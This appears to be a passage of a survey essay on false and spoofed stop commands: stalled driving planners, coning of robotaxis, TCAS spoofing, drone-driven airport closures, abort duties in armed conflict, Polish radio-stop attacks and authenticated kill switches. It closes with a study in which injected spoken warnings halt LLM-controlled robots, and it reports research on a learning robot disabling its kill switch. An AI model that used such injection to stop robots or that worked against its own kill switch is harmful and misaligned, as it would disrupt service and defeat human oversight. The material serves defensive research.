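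Some learned planners have the opposite fault and brake too little. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two of them in scenes where the car ahead brakes. One planner failed in 57 per cent of these scenes, compared with 14 per cent in the comparison runs. The other failed in 28 per cent, compared with 9 per cent. Almost every failure was a collision with the braking car. But the tests were designed to find collisions, so a planner that stopped for no reason could have passed them.

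Rule-based planners are still in use. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested version 7.0 of Apollo, counting collisions, immobility and failure to complete the journey as faults. They found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes. Patches for four of these causes removed the problem without apparent side effects. The researchers were looking for bugs and did not consider an attacker, and their total does not show how many of PlanFuzz's nine flaws remained.

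None of these studies repeats the PlanFuzz test on a learned planner, so it is not known whether harmless roadside objects would stop one. A learned planner may not have a fixed buffer that an outsider can look up and subtract from the lane width. Without one, its developers also find it harder to show that the car will keep driving when it should.

### Cones on robotaxis

Cars in commercial service have stalled for apparently similar reasons. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that were not blocking its way and had not been put there to stop it. Remote staff tried to help twice and made matters worse, and a roadside team had to drive out. The display inside the car showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but there was no official explanation.

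In July 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began deliberately immobilising Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed put until somebody removed the cones. The group opposed the expansion of both companies' paid services, which California's regulator was about to vote on, and published videos so that others could copy the method. Waymo called the protest vandalism. The regulator approved the expansion in August.

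"Coning", as the method became known, required no knowledge of the software. Like the PlanFuzz attacks, it exploited the car's preference for stopping, but a planning invariant would not class this stop as a mistake, because a car with an unknown object on its bonnet has good reason not to drive. A better estimate of lane width would not have helped. The protesters also relied on a driverless car having nobody on board to remove the cone.

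Human drivers had already found a milder version of this tactic. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber of people "bullying" the companies' self-driving cars, for example by driving past a Waymo car at a stop sign because it was too cautious to pull away.

### False aircraft and real avoidance orders

Airliners have a safety zone that is measured mainly in time. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders answer automatically. The delay before each answer gives the distance, and a series of answers gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates how long the crew has:

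time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets that are 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second would meet in 25 seconds. The collision avoidance system TCAS first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the time left falls below a threshold of about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues an order called a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their orders so that the aircraft move apart.

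Pilots are trained to follow a TCAS order at once, even when it contradicts the air traffic controller. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and 71 people died. The collision showed why the rule is needed, but the rule also allows anyone who can produce a convincing false intruder to make an airliner change altitude.

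Fooling TCAS with a false aircraft is harder than the forged position reports described by Behzadan and Munir suggest. TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft with its own queries, so it does not issue orders based on a broadcast position alone. An attacker has to answer those queries, and each answer must arrive when a reply from a real aircraft at that distance would.

In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) made certified aircraft equipment issue avoidance orders against aircraft that did not exist. They put the range of the attack at up to 4.2 kilometres. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of the flaw and said that no fix was available. It considered an attack unlikely outside a laboratory because the necessary conditions are very specific. A related flaw allows an attacker to suppress genuine avoidance orders, but CISA said newer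 equipment could remove that flaw.

False alerts have since reached real cockpits, apparently by accident. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received collision warnings when no other aircraft was near. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the warnings while testing counter-drone equipment.

### What pilots do when the warnings continue

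In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) put 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator and simulated attacks on the aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS), ground-proximity warning system and radio guidance for landing. The attacks led to avoidance manoeuvres, abandoned approaches and diversions to other airports. They also increased the pilots' workload and reduced their trust in the equipment.

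Across all three attacks, pilots eventually ignored the affected system or switched it off in 38 per cent of cases. With TCAS, they could also choose a setting that still shows nearby traffic but no longer issues avoidance orders. Pilots who received repeated false orders had good reason to use this setting, since each unnecessary climb or descent carries its own risk, but it left the aircraft with less protection against a real collision.

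The study is direct evidence that false trips can lead trained people to give up a safeguard. For drones, this was only a plausible guess. The exact percentage deserves less weight, because the study had only thirty pilots and people may switch off a warning more readily in a simulator than with passengers on board. Whether switching it off is sensible depends on how often the warning is false, which the pilots could not know. Ninety-three per cent of them thought that training for such attacks could be valuable.

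### Drones and closed airspace

The safety zone around a fire or airport protects crewed aircraft from drones, and people decide whether to close it. Fire services commonly ground or redirect their aircraft when someone sees a drone nearby, so a drone can interrupt the work without hitting anything. On 9 January 2025, a drone hit an aeroplane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, tearing a hole in its wing and putting it out of service for several days. The drone's operator pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely. He had wanted to look at the fire damage and had lost sight of the drone, so the collision was reckless but not an attempt to stop the firefighting.

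The best-known airport closure may not have involved an intruding drone. Gatwick, near London, closed its runway on the evening of 19 December 2018 after reports of drones, and the disruption lasted until 21 December, affecting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police counted 129 sightings and considered 109 credible, but they did not identify a drone or its operator. They arrested two people, released them without charge and later paid them compensation. The chief constable acknowledged that some witnesses may have seen the police's own drones.

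The runway did close, but the presence of a hostile drone is only probable on the police's account, not proven, and the motive is unknown. Gatwick is therefore a poor example of a successful drone attack, although people often cite it as one. It does show how hard such a closure is to end, because one credible sighting is enough to shut a runway, but the airport must be satisfied that nothing is there before reopening it, and every new report restarts the process. Someone might be able to prolong a closure just by making believable reports, though there is no evidence that anyone did so at Gatwick.

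Similar uncertainty surrounded a series of airport closures in Europe in the autumn of 2025. Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for about four hours on 22 September after sightings of large drones. Oslo closed for about three hours, and Munich suspended flights from late evening until early morning on two consecutive nights at the start of October. Danish police described the operator as capable, and the prime minister said she could not rule out Russia. At the time, however, the authorities had neither recovered a drone nor identified a suspect.

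From October 2025, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly forced Vilnius Airport in Lithuania to close. Border guards recovered many of them, so there was no doubt about what the objects were. The closures did not help the smugglers deliver cigarettes. The Lithuanian government accused Belarus of allowing the flights to cause disruption, and declared a state of emergency in December. Belarus rejected the accusation. A state that wanted to close a neighbour's airport could gain a good deal just by tolerating smugglers, but the recovered balloons are not enough to establish whether Belarus intended the closures.

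### Boats in launch danger areas

Rocket ranges close large areas of sea in case a rocket fails or drops debris. A launch window may last only a few minutes, so a single boat can delay a launch by a day. In October 2014, a sailing boat off Virginia delayed the launch of an Antares rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station. In January 2022, a cruise ship delayed a SpaceX launch in Florida until the next day. Neither crew appears to have intended to stop the launch.

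The Antares rocket exploded seconds after lift-off the following evening. The debris fell close to the launch pad, far from where the boat had been, so the postponement probably saved nobody, but the explosion shows why ranges prefer to wait until the area is clear.

In July 1989, Greenpeace activists sailed into the US Navy's Trident II missile test area off Florida to stop a launch. Their presence alone made launching unacceptable, so the Navy postponed the test. When they returned in December, Navy vessels rammed their ship and forced it away, and the test went ahead.

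## Civilians, protected emblems and surrender as reasons to abort an attack

The protesters in the Trident test area could stop a launch because the US Navy would not fire a missile while their boat was in danger. In war, the law sometimes requires the same restraint. An attack that was lawful when ordered can become unlawful before the weapon arrives. This can happen if, for example, a bus full of civilians stops beside the target or the soldiers there put up their hands, and the enemy can arrange either one.

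### When the law requires an abort

The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Most states have joined it. The United States has not, though it has its own policy on human judgment over the use of force. Under the article, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that:

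- the target is not a military one,
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or
- the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Article 41 also prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in enemy hands, clearly show that they want to surrender, or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

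A designer could turn some of these conditions into abort triggers fairly directly. A weapon can carry a list of hospital coordinates, or software that recognises a red cross. Excessive harm is much harder to turn into a trigger, because it depends on weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the weapon can observe only the civilians. A camera may be able to count the people in a yard, but the advantage of destroying the truck parked there depends on the commander's plans. People could set a limit before launch, so that the weapon aborts if it counts, say, more than two civilians near the truck. But the situation may have changed since they set the limit, and an enemy who guesses it can bring enough people to the truck to trigger an abort.

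The delay between the decision and the strike matters most for autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the surroundings trigger such a weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026) that a fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon and before it fires. If the operator has lost the link by then, as happens with target lock in Ukraine, only the weapon could detect the change.

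### How an enemy can exploit the duty

Placing civilians near a target is the hardest tactic to counter, because the civilians are real. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians to shield military objectives or to make a place immune from attack. But under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. The civilians did not commit the violation and may have had no choice about being there.

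Bosnian Serb forces used a similar method in May 1995. After NATO air strikes near Pale, they seized more than 200 United Nations peacekeepers and observers and chained some of them to possible targets. NATO stopped the strikes. Most of the hostages were soldiers, not civilians, but their captors counted on the same reluctance to harm them.

A false emblem is different because the protection it claims does not exist. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other protective signs. Article 37 forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely leading him to believe that the law protects someone. A unit that paints a red cross on its ammunition store to avoid being bombed violates Article 38, but it violates Article 37 only if it then uses the deception to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Governments have misused the emblem too. Colombia's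 president admitted that a member of the team that rescued 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas in 2008 had worn a red cross.

Additional Protocol I lists feigned surrender as an example of perfidy, but it prohibits perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture an adversary. A soldier who raises his hands to lure troops into the open and then shoots them commits perfidy. The case is less clear if he raises his hands only to make a drone turn away and then runs, although he loses his protection by trying to escape.

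| What the enemy does | Main rule against it | What the attacker must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Puts civilians near a target | Article 51(7) | Call off the attack if the expected harm to them is excessive |
| Puts a false emblem on a military site | Article 38 | Do everything feasible to verify what the site is; if it is military, it remains a lawful target |
| Pretends to surrender | Article 37, if the pretence serves to kill, injure or capture | Spare anyone who clearly surrenders, until a hostile act or an attempt to escape |

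An earlier false surrender does not remove the protection of someone who later really surrenders, so a drone has to tell the two apart. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which takes a favourable view of autonomous weapons, describes critics' common objection that these weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues of an attempt to surrender. Human operators can sometimes recognise such cues from a distance. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its operators understood him and led him to their lines.

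### A weapon that can refuse a target

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building some restraint into the weapon itself, which they call "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. A human chooses the target as usual. If the weapon then detects an unexpected protected symbol, protected site or sign of surrender in the area it is about to hit, it overrides the order and carries out a fail-safe response.

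Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with more ambitious designs such as roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which would check every proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. That requires a machine to reason about proportionality, and they doubt that it can do so reliably. MinAI never decides that an attack is permissible. It only has a short list of reasons to stop, and the normal procedures for choosing targets remain in place. Galliott and Scholz suggest that legal reviews of new weapons could eventually treat MinAI as a recommended standard.

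In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without loading it. A system that compared the aim point with that list could have held fire without recognising faces or flags. An enemy would also find it harder to alter the list than to paint a false protected emblem on a roof.

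### What happens when the enemy copies the symbol

The obvious objection to MinAI is that fighters will put red crosses on whatever they want to protect. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, but they accept that many fighters ignore the law, so they rely mostly on practical safeguards. Planners can check a suspicious site with the Red Cross, and wide-area surveillance may reveal that a symbol has newly appeared. The weapon also reacts only to *unexpected* symbols, so it does not abort for a red cross that planners already know about and have concluded is false. It logs its actions for later review.

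This is a reasonable answer for a fixed target. A false cross on a depot might stop the first attack, but planners would notice it in the log and could order a second attack once they had established what the building was. The attacker loses a weapon or a few days. But a mobile rocket launcher needs only a few minutes to get away, so a flag that its crew unrolls when they hear a drone could save it every time.

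The proposed check with the Red Cross is also less reliable than it sounds. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, point out that no central body controls or distributes the emblem. The competent authority on each side decides where to display it. The Red Cross can say whether a site is its own, but it may know nothing about an enemy army's field hospital.

Galliott and Scholz also consider patterns that a weapon would classify as a red cross but a person would not notice. They cite a 2017 experiment in which altered stop signs that had fooled one kind of image software did not fool another, and conclude that a pattern that fools every kind is hard to imagine outside the laboratory. The 2026 simulation in which patterned clothes made a car stop for a false stop sign gives some reason to doubt this. A hidden pattern would be useful to an enemy because human observers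 would see nothing suspicious to check. But it is easier to paint a visible red cross, which the software would correctly recognise.

The safeguard can still matter when the enemy attacks the weapon's sensors, because the soldiers who blind the weapon may be defending a position next to a hospital. Galliott and Scholz see little need for it in this case, since they would not expect a protected site to fight back. Designers still have to choose whether a blinded weapon aborts, which lets the enemy stop it with smoke, or carries on without the safeguard when it has the least information about its target.

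The reply is right that imitation does not make MinAI pointless. MinAI would still prevent mistakes wherever nobody is trying to deceive it, and a human pilot who sees a red cross faces the same deception. The reply does not show that imitation would take the attacker little money or effort. Every copy of the weapon also follows the same rule, so a trick that works once will probably work again until someone changes the software. After enough false crosses, soldiers might switch the function off, as airline pilots in a simulator did with false collision warnings, and patients in real hospitals would lose its protection.

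### The digital emblem in 2026

The ICRC is developing an emblem that an attacker can authenticate, but it would mark the servers and networks of medical services and Red Cross organisations rather than buildings. On 9 July 2026, at the physics laboratory CERN, the ICRC presented a prototype it had developed with the university ETH Zurich. It uses a cryptographic signature, which others can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype, and a second phase of testing and refinement will take several years.

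The digital emblem has no legal status yet. To give it one, states would have to amend an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, are working on the technical side. ITU's technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, is still under study and is due in January 2028. It is also unsettled who will certify that an organisation is humanitarian, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026).

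The most useful document for the problem of misuse is an IETF working draft from June. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, start from the attacker's incentives. Armed forces will look for the emblem only if they are confident that their targets cannot fake it, and that looking will not warn the target of an attack. The draft therefore requires several protections:

- An attacker must be able to verify that the emblem is authentic and belongs to the particular system, so that copying it to another server does not work.
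- A state or another competent authority must have authorised whoever issues it.
- The system must allow for stolen keys, for example by cancelling them or making credentials expire quickly.
- Checking must be undetectable. Otherwise anyone could use an emblem as an alarm that reveals when an intruder is looking around.

The owner must also be able to remove the emblem, because displaying it can attract attacks.

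These measures deal well with forgery by outsiders, but less well with a dishonest authority. A signature proves who vouched for a server but can't prove that the server does only medical work, so if a government vouched for a military server, its emblem would pass the technical test. The ICRC wants no central body to authorise each use, so the remedy would have to come from the law. Gisel told Swissinfo that writing the emblem into the treaties would extend states' existing duty to suppress misuse, including attempts to protect military systems. The signature would also provide better evidence of who was responsible than a painted emblem does.

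None of this yet helps a drone decide whether a lorry is an ambulance, because the current design identifies a protected system by its internet domain name, which a lorry does not have. Fainchtein and colleagues mention a possible extension in which a chip would mark whatever it is attached to, but someone could move a genuine chip to an ammunition lorry. *A Next Generation Protective Emblem*, a proposal for fully autonomous warfare, lists existing markings that machines can detect, such as infrared patches, radio signals and radar beacons. Detecting one does not establish that its user is entitled to it. A weapon also cannot use a signature to check whether a soldier with raised hands is sincere.

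### Whether exploitability justifies removing the abort

A commander might argue that a weapon should have no abort function, because one that the enemy can stop at will is useless. This is partly right, since Article 57 places its duty on people and does not require every weapon to have an abort function. Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can call back, if they have first taken the necessary precautions.

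The law also requires less restraint than a cautious designer might build in. It forbids excessive civilian harm, not every attack with a civilian nearby, so a weapon that aborts whenever it detects a civilian is stricter than the treaty requires. An attacker can also suspend an attack instead of cancelling it if the reason for stopping may pass, and the weapon could wait, ask a person or return later. Within these limits, commanders can considerably reduce the effect of false aborts.

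There is some dispute about how far the limits extend when the enemy uses human shields. Britain's 2004 military manual says that an attacker must still take precautions, but may consider the enemy's unlawful conduct when judging whether the harm to civilians is excessive. Critics fear that this makes a shielded civilian count for less, which is difficult to reconcile with Article 51(8). Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which raises the question of whether volunteering as a shield counts as direct participation. The ICRC's 2009 guidance says that it may when volunteers physically block troops on the ground, but that it generally does not when they stand near the target of an air strike, because their presence is then a legal obstacle rather than a physical one.

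However, the commander's argument fails if the purpose of removing the abort is to attack regardless of who is there. The commander still has a duty to call off an unlawful attack, and has only made it harder to fulfil. The treaty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Algeria's declaration on the treaty, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, judges feasibility by the information and means available at the time. On that reading, an army that disables a working abort will find it hard to claim that it did everything feasible, though no court appears to have settled the point for autonomous weapons.

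Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects and able to limit them as the law requires. A weapon without an abort can meet that standard where there are no civilians. Gisel gives the example of ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles on the high seas, where the risk to civilians is limited. In a town, the user would need some other way to keep the attack lawful. Removing the abort therefore has its own tactical disadvantage, because a commander can lawfully use the weapon in fewer places.

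States have not agreed to negotiate more specific rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) reported with regret that in November 2026 they failed to adopt a mandate for talks on a binding agreement at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for the subject.

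## Stop commands without proof of sender: radio signals, kill switches and spoken warnings

Unlike a digital emblem, whose signature proves who vouched for the protected system, many stop commands carry no proof of who sent them. They are designed this way for good reason, since the first person to notice a danger may be a passer-by, a new employee or a child. A red emergency button in a factory works for anyone who can reach it, because the machine might injure somebody while a password was being entered.

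A designer therefore has to choose between checking the sender, which may make the machine ignore a genuine warning from a stranger, and obeying every stop command, including false ones. Obeying false commands is usually tolerable with a factory button, because whoever presses it has to be in the building, where others can see them, and the button stops only one machine. But someone sending a radio command can be out of sight, and a single transmission can stop every machine within range.

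### The Polish radio-stop

Polish trains carry a radio alarm called radio-stop. When a locomotive receives the signal, its emergency brakes come on. A signaller who learns of an obstacle on the line can stop every equipped train nearby without working out which ones are approaching. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, relaying a report by Wired, explains that the radio system had neither encryption nor authentication, so anyone who sent a signal in the right form could stop a train.

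On 26 August 2023, somebody sent the signal near Szczecin, stopping at least 20 trains and halting traffic for hours. The sender then broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that false alarms had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains by the end of the weekend. On the following Tuesday, false alarms stopped another 25 passenger trains in four regions. A railway spokesman told TVN24 that the passengers had been in no danger (*Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*).

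The anthem made people suspect Russia, and the Polish security official Stanisław Żaryn said Russia and Belarus were trying to destabilise the country. The first arrests were in the eastern city of Białystok, where police detained two men, one of them a serving police officer, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. A court later convicted both of deliberately creating a false impression of danger on 27 August, when their signals stopped or could have stopped 18 trains. It rejected the prosecution's claim that they had endangered property on a large scale. According to TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary*, an appeal court reduced the sentences to a year in prison for one man and a fine of 16,000 zlotys for the other, who had helped to uncover the facts. The charges concerned trains in the Białystok region, so the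 verdict does not establish who stopped the trains near Szczecin.

People had been misusing the signal for years. The Polish rail bulletin Z Biegiem Szyn reports that the rail regulator had been recording about 500 unlawful signals a year. In 2018 the regulator blamed the signal's simplicity and mentioned thieves who stopped freight trains to steal fuel and crushed stone. An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* said that the number of incidents in August 2023 was no higher than usual. He added that cybersecurity centres cannot detect these attacks, because the signal goes straight to the locomotive without entering a computer network.

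The railway could tolerate so many false alarms because it had a quick rule for resuming traffic. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the track operator PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, described it in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*. The traffic controller and the driver check at once whether the alarm came from their area, and if it did not, the train leaves within minutes. The long delays near Szczecin suggest that this works less well when many trains stop together. Staff must also judge each alarm for themselves, after years in which hundreds were false.

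Merchel insisted that a false radio-stop does not create danger. But Poland's internal security agency, ABW (2025), says a 57-year-old man in Wrocław risked causing a major disaster by stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. It does not explain how the stops could have led to one. Both judgements may be reasonable, because a stopped train is normally safe but passengers are harder to evacuate from a bridge. Several agencies spent months on the case before they caught him in the act in April 2025.

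### A replacement that takes years

In 2023, Merchel promised to replace analogue radios with digital ones faster. He estimated the cost at about 200 million zlotys, most of which the train companies would have to pay, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. He expected the work to take another year, and the companies still had 42 per cent of their devices to replace.

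In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry described two measures to parliament, one of which was a modified analogue alarm that would be harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The track operator had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle the new alarm, but had not yet analysed whether the change was feasible. A more complicated signal may still not prove who sent it, and if it is the same every time, an attacker may be able to record it and play it back.

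The second measure was GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways. The ministry expected it to prevent unauthorised alarms because alarm signals would be encoded. The network covered about 1,600 kilometres of line, and a project to equip some 13,800 kilometres was under way. But the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule, so the ministry could not give a completion date. It said the railway could not completely switch off the analogue radio-stop until the digital network was running.

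The operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, started using GSM-R on its first lines in December 2025. Its *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced an extension to about 1,500 kilometres and said that the system "significantly" reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms, a more cautious claim than the ministry's. Someone can still forge the analogue alarm wherever trains have to obey it, however good the digital one is.

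A digital network failure can also stop far more trains. On the evening of 23 June 2026, trains across Germany waited in stations for about two hours after the digital radio system broke down, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). After a GSM-R fault disrupted trains across southern England, Sear wrote in *Weekly Wrap* that the only responsible course is to limit or stop services if drivers may be unable to receive an emergency call. An attacker who can no longer forge an alarm may therefore be able to stop trains by disabling the network, although that is likely to be much harder than imitating an unprotected signal.

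### Authenticating a kill switch

Riedl and Harrison (2017) argue in *Enter the Matrix* that autonomous machines that work around people will probably always need a kill switch. The switch gives a person the final authority to interrupt a machine that has been given the wrong goal, misread its surroundings or not finished learning its task. If the switch works by radio or over the internet, the machine needs a way to tell its operator from everyone else.

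In a simple design, the operator and the machine share a secret key *k*. To stop the machine, the operator sends the command *m*, a counter *n* that goes up with every message, and a tag:

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*, *n*)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that is easy to calculate with the secret key and practically impossible to calculate without it. The machine recalculates the tag for each stop command and obeys only if the result matches the tag it received and it has not seen the command's counter value before. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a genuine stop command and sending it again later.

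With this check in place, an outsider who knows what a stop command looks like still cannot produce a valid one. The tag proves only that the sender had the key, not that there is a danger or that the sender obtained the key honestly. The check also prevents passers-by from stopping the machine, so it might be sensible to provide both a button on the machine that anyone can press and an authenticated command for use at a distance.

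Authentication does not help a command that never arrives, so the designer also has to decide what silence means. One option is to let the machine run until it receives a valid stop. The other is to let it run only while it keeps receiving valid permission, so that it stops when the last permission expires. They fail in nearly opposite ways:

| What goes wrong | Machine that runs until told to stop | Machine that runs only with permission |
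|---|---|---|
| The link fails or somebody jams it | The operator cannot stop it remotely | It stops when the permission expires |
| The operator loses the key | The operator cannot stop it remotely | It stops, and stays stopped until it has a new key |
| An attacker steals the key | The attacker can stop it at will | The attacker can keep it running after the operator withdraws permission |

The permission design is safer if the main worry is a machine out of control, but it lets an attacker stop the machine by jamming, without needing a key. If each permission lasts two seconds, a robot will stop in every lift and behind every thick wall. If it lasts ten minutes, brief interference does no harm, but a dangerous robot that has lost its link can keep going for up to ten minutes.

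Keys themselves need protection. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that use large AI models, cites research which found that key storage in ROS 2, a widely used robot software, can remain exposed even with the security features switched on. Only two of the 61 defences in the survey cover networks, credentials and similar infrastructure, compared with six of the 58 attacks. These numbers measure what researchers have studied, not how often such attacks happen.

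### One command for a whole fleet

A company with a thousand robots has good reason to want a single command that stops them all, for example if a software update turns out to be dangerous. But anyone who steals the key to that command can stop the whole service.

Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any given key. If 1,000 robots share one key, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all of them. If each robot has its own key and the thefts are independent, the attacker steals ten keys on average, and the chance of losing the whole fleet is practically zero (0.01 to the power of 1,000). The expected loss is ten robots in both cases, but a company can work around ten missing robots much more easily than a thousand.

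Separate keys give this protection only if the company stores them separately, because if they are all on one server, an attacker needs to break into only that server. If every robot holds the same secret key, someone who captures one robot may be able to extract the key and command the others. Digital signatures, which the digital emblem also uses, avoid this because only the operator holds the secret key. The company could also require a second person's approval for a fleet-wide stop, or divide the fleet into groups, but either would slow a genuine emergency stop.

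False stops could also change the behaviour of a robot that learns while it works. Riedl and Harrison mainly worry that such a robot might discover that the kill switch reduces its reward and learn to disable it. In their small simulated world, a robot that could earn 9,967 points without interruptions earned 5,655 once a simulated person began pressing the switch after training. They propose connecting the interrupted robot to a virtual world where it keeps earning reward. They also suggest that a robot may never learn to disable the switch if interruptions are rare and it can easily resume work. An attacker who repeatedly presses an unprotected switch would make interruptions frequent and work harder to resume, though Riedl and Harrison did not test this.

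Authentication cannot protect an operator from someone who built the stop into the machine. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes a possible case in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. A Polish maintenance company found that 30 trains would not run after servicing, even though nothing was wrong with them, and hired hackers to find out why. The hackers found software that produced false failures under certain conditions, such as when a train spent more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. They suspected that the manufacturer, which had lost the maintenance contract, had done this on purpose. If this unconfirmed suspicion is correct, the trains received no forged command, so checking the sender would have made no difference.

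### A spoken warning as a stop command

Some newer robots use a language model to choose their actions, so ordinary speech can act as a stop command. Speech-recognition software turns the sound from a microphone into text, which the model receives together with the camera image and its instructions. This input may contain nothing to show whether the words came from the owner, a visitor or a loudspeaker.

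Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied what happens when an attacker adds a short, plausible warning to this text. The robot, controlled by a large language model (LLM), understands the warning and stops, as it should if the warning were true. Denial of service usually means overloading a computer until it can no longer answer, but this attack doesn't overload anything.

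Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot controlled by a model. At each step, the model received a realistic computer-generated picture of a room, a transcript of what the microphone had heard, the conversation so far and a task such as fetching a baby's bottle. It then chose one of 25 actions, including moving, picking something up, stopping, alerting a person and merely acknowledging a message. They tested four models with 15 phrases in English and Chinese, some ordering the robot to stop and others reporting a hazard. The attacker could not change the picture, the task or the robot's permanent instructions, and did not need to know how the model worked.

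Across all 15 phrases, undefended models stopped in roughly 10 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with under 0.5 per cent when there was no warning. The rate varied greatly with the wording, and direct orders to stop worked better than descriptions of a hazard. Among the hazards, warnings about an overheating motor were the most effective, probably because overheating would not be visible on camera. Warnings about a spill rarely stopped the robot, since the picture showed a dry floor.

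Steinberg and Gal then took the six strongest phrases and compared repeating one of them with combining several:

| Model | One phrase | Same phrase three times | Two different phrases | Three different phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 29.2% | 65.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

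The study's introduction attributes the 98.3 per cent for Gemini to conversations of several turns, but in the results this figure comes from single decisions in which the model read three different warnings. In the four-turn conversations, the highest rate of complete stops was 87.0 per cent, for Qwen. The introduction also says that two different phrases are two to four times as effective as a repeated one. In the results, two different phrases were at most about twice as effective as the same phrase said twice, and for Gemini there was hardly any difference.

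Still, every model was more likely to stop after varied warnings than after repeated ones. Three of the four were less likely to stop when given the same warning three times than when given it once. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, much as an engineer would take two different alarms more seriously than one. The models mentioned more than one type of signal in their written reasoning for 63 per cent of the stops after varied warnings, compared with 46 per cent after repeated ones, which gives this explanation some support.

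A simpler explanation is that three phrases give the attacker three chances to hit on one that works. To test this, Steinberg and Gal compared pairs of stop orders with pairs that combined a stop order and a hazard warning. The mixed pairs succeeded 31.3 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the pairs of stop orders, although hazard warnings are weak on their own. With three phrases, the gap grew to almost eight percentage points. That counts against the simpler explanation but does not rule it out, and Steinberg and Gal call the corroboration account a hypothesis. If it is right, the models treat several warnings from one person as if they came from separate sources, an error that a designer of redundant sensors would recognise.

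### Telling the robot to be sceptical

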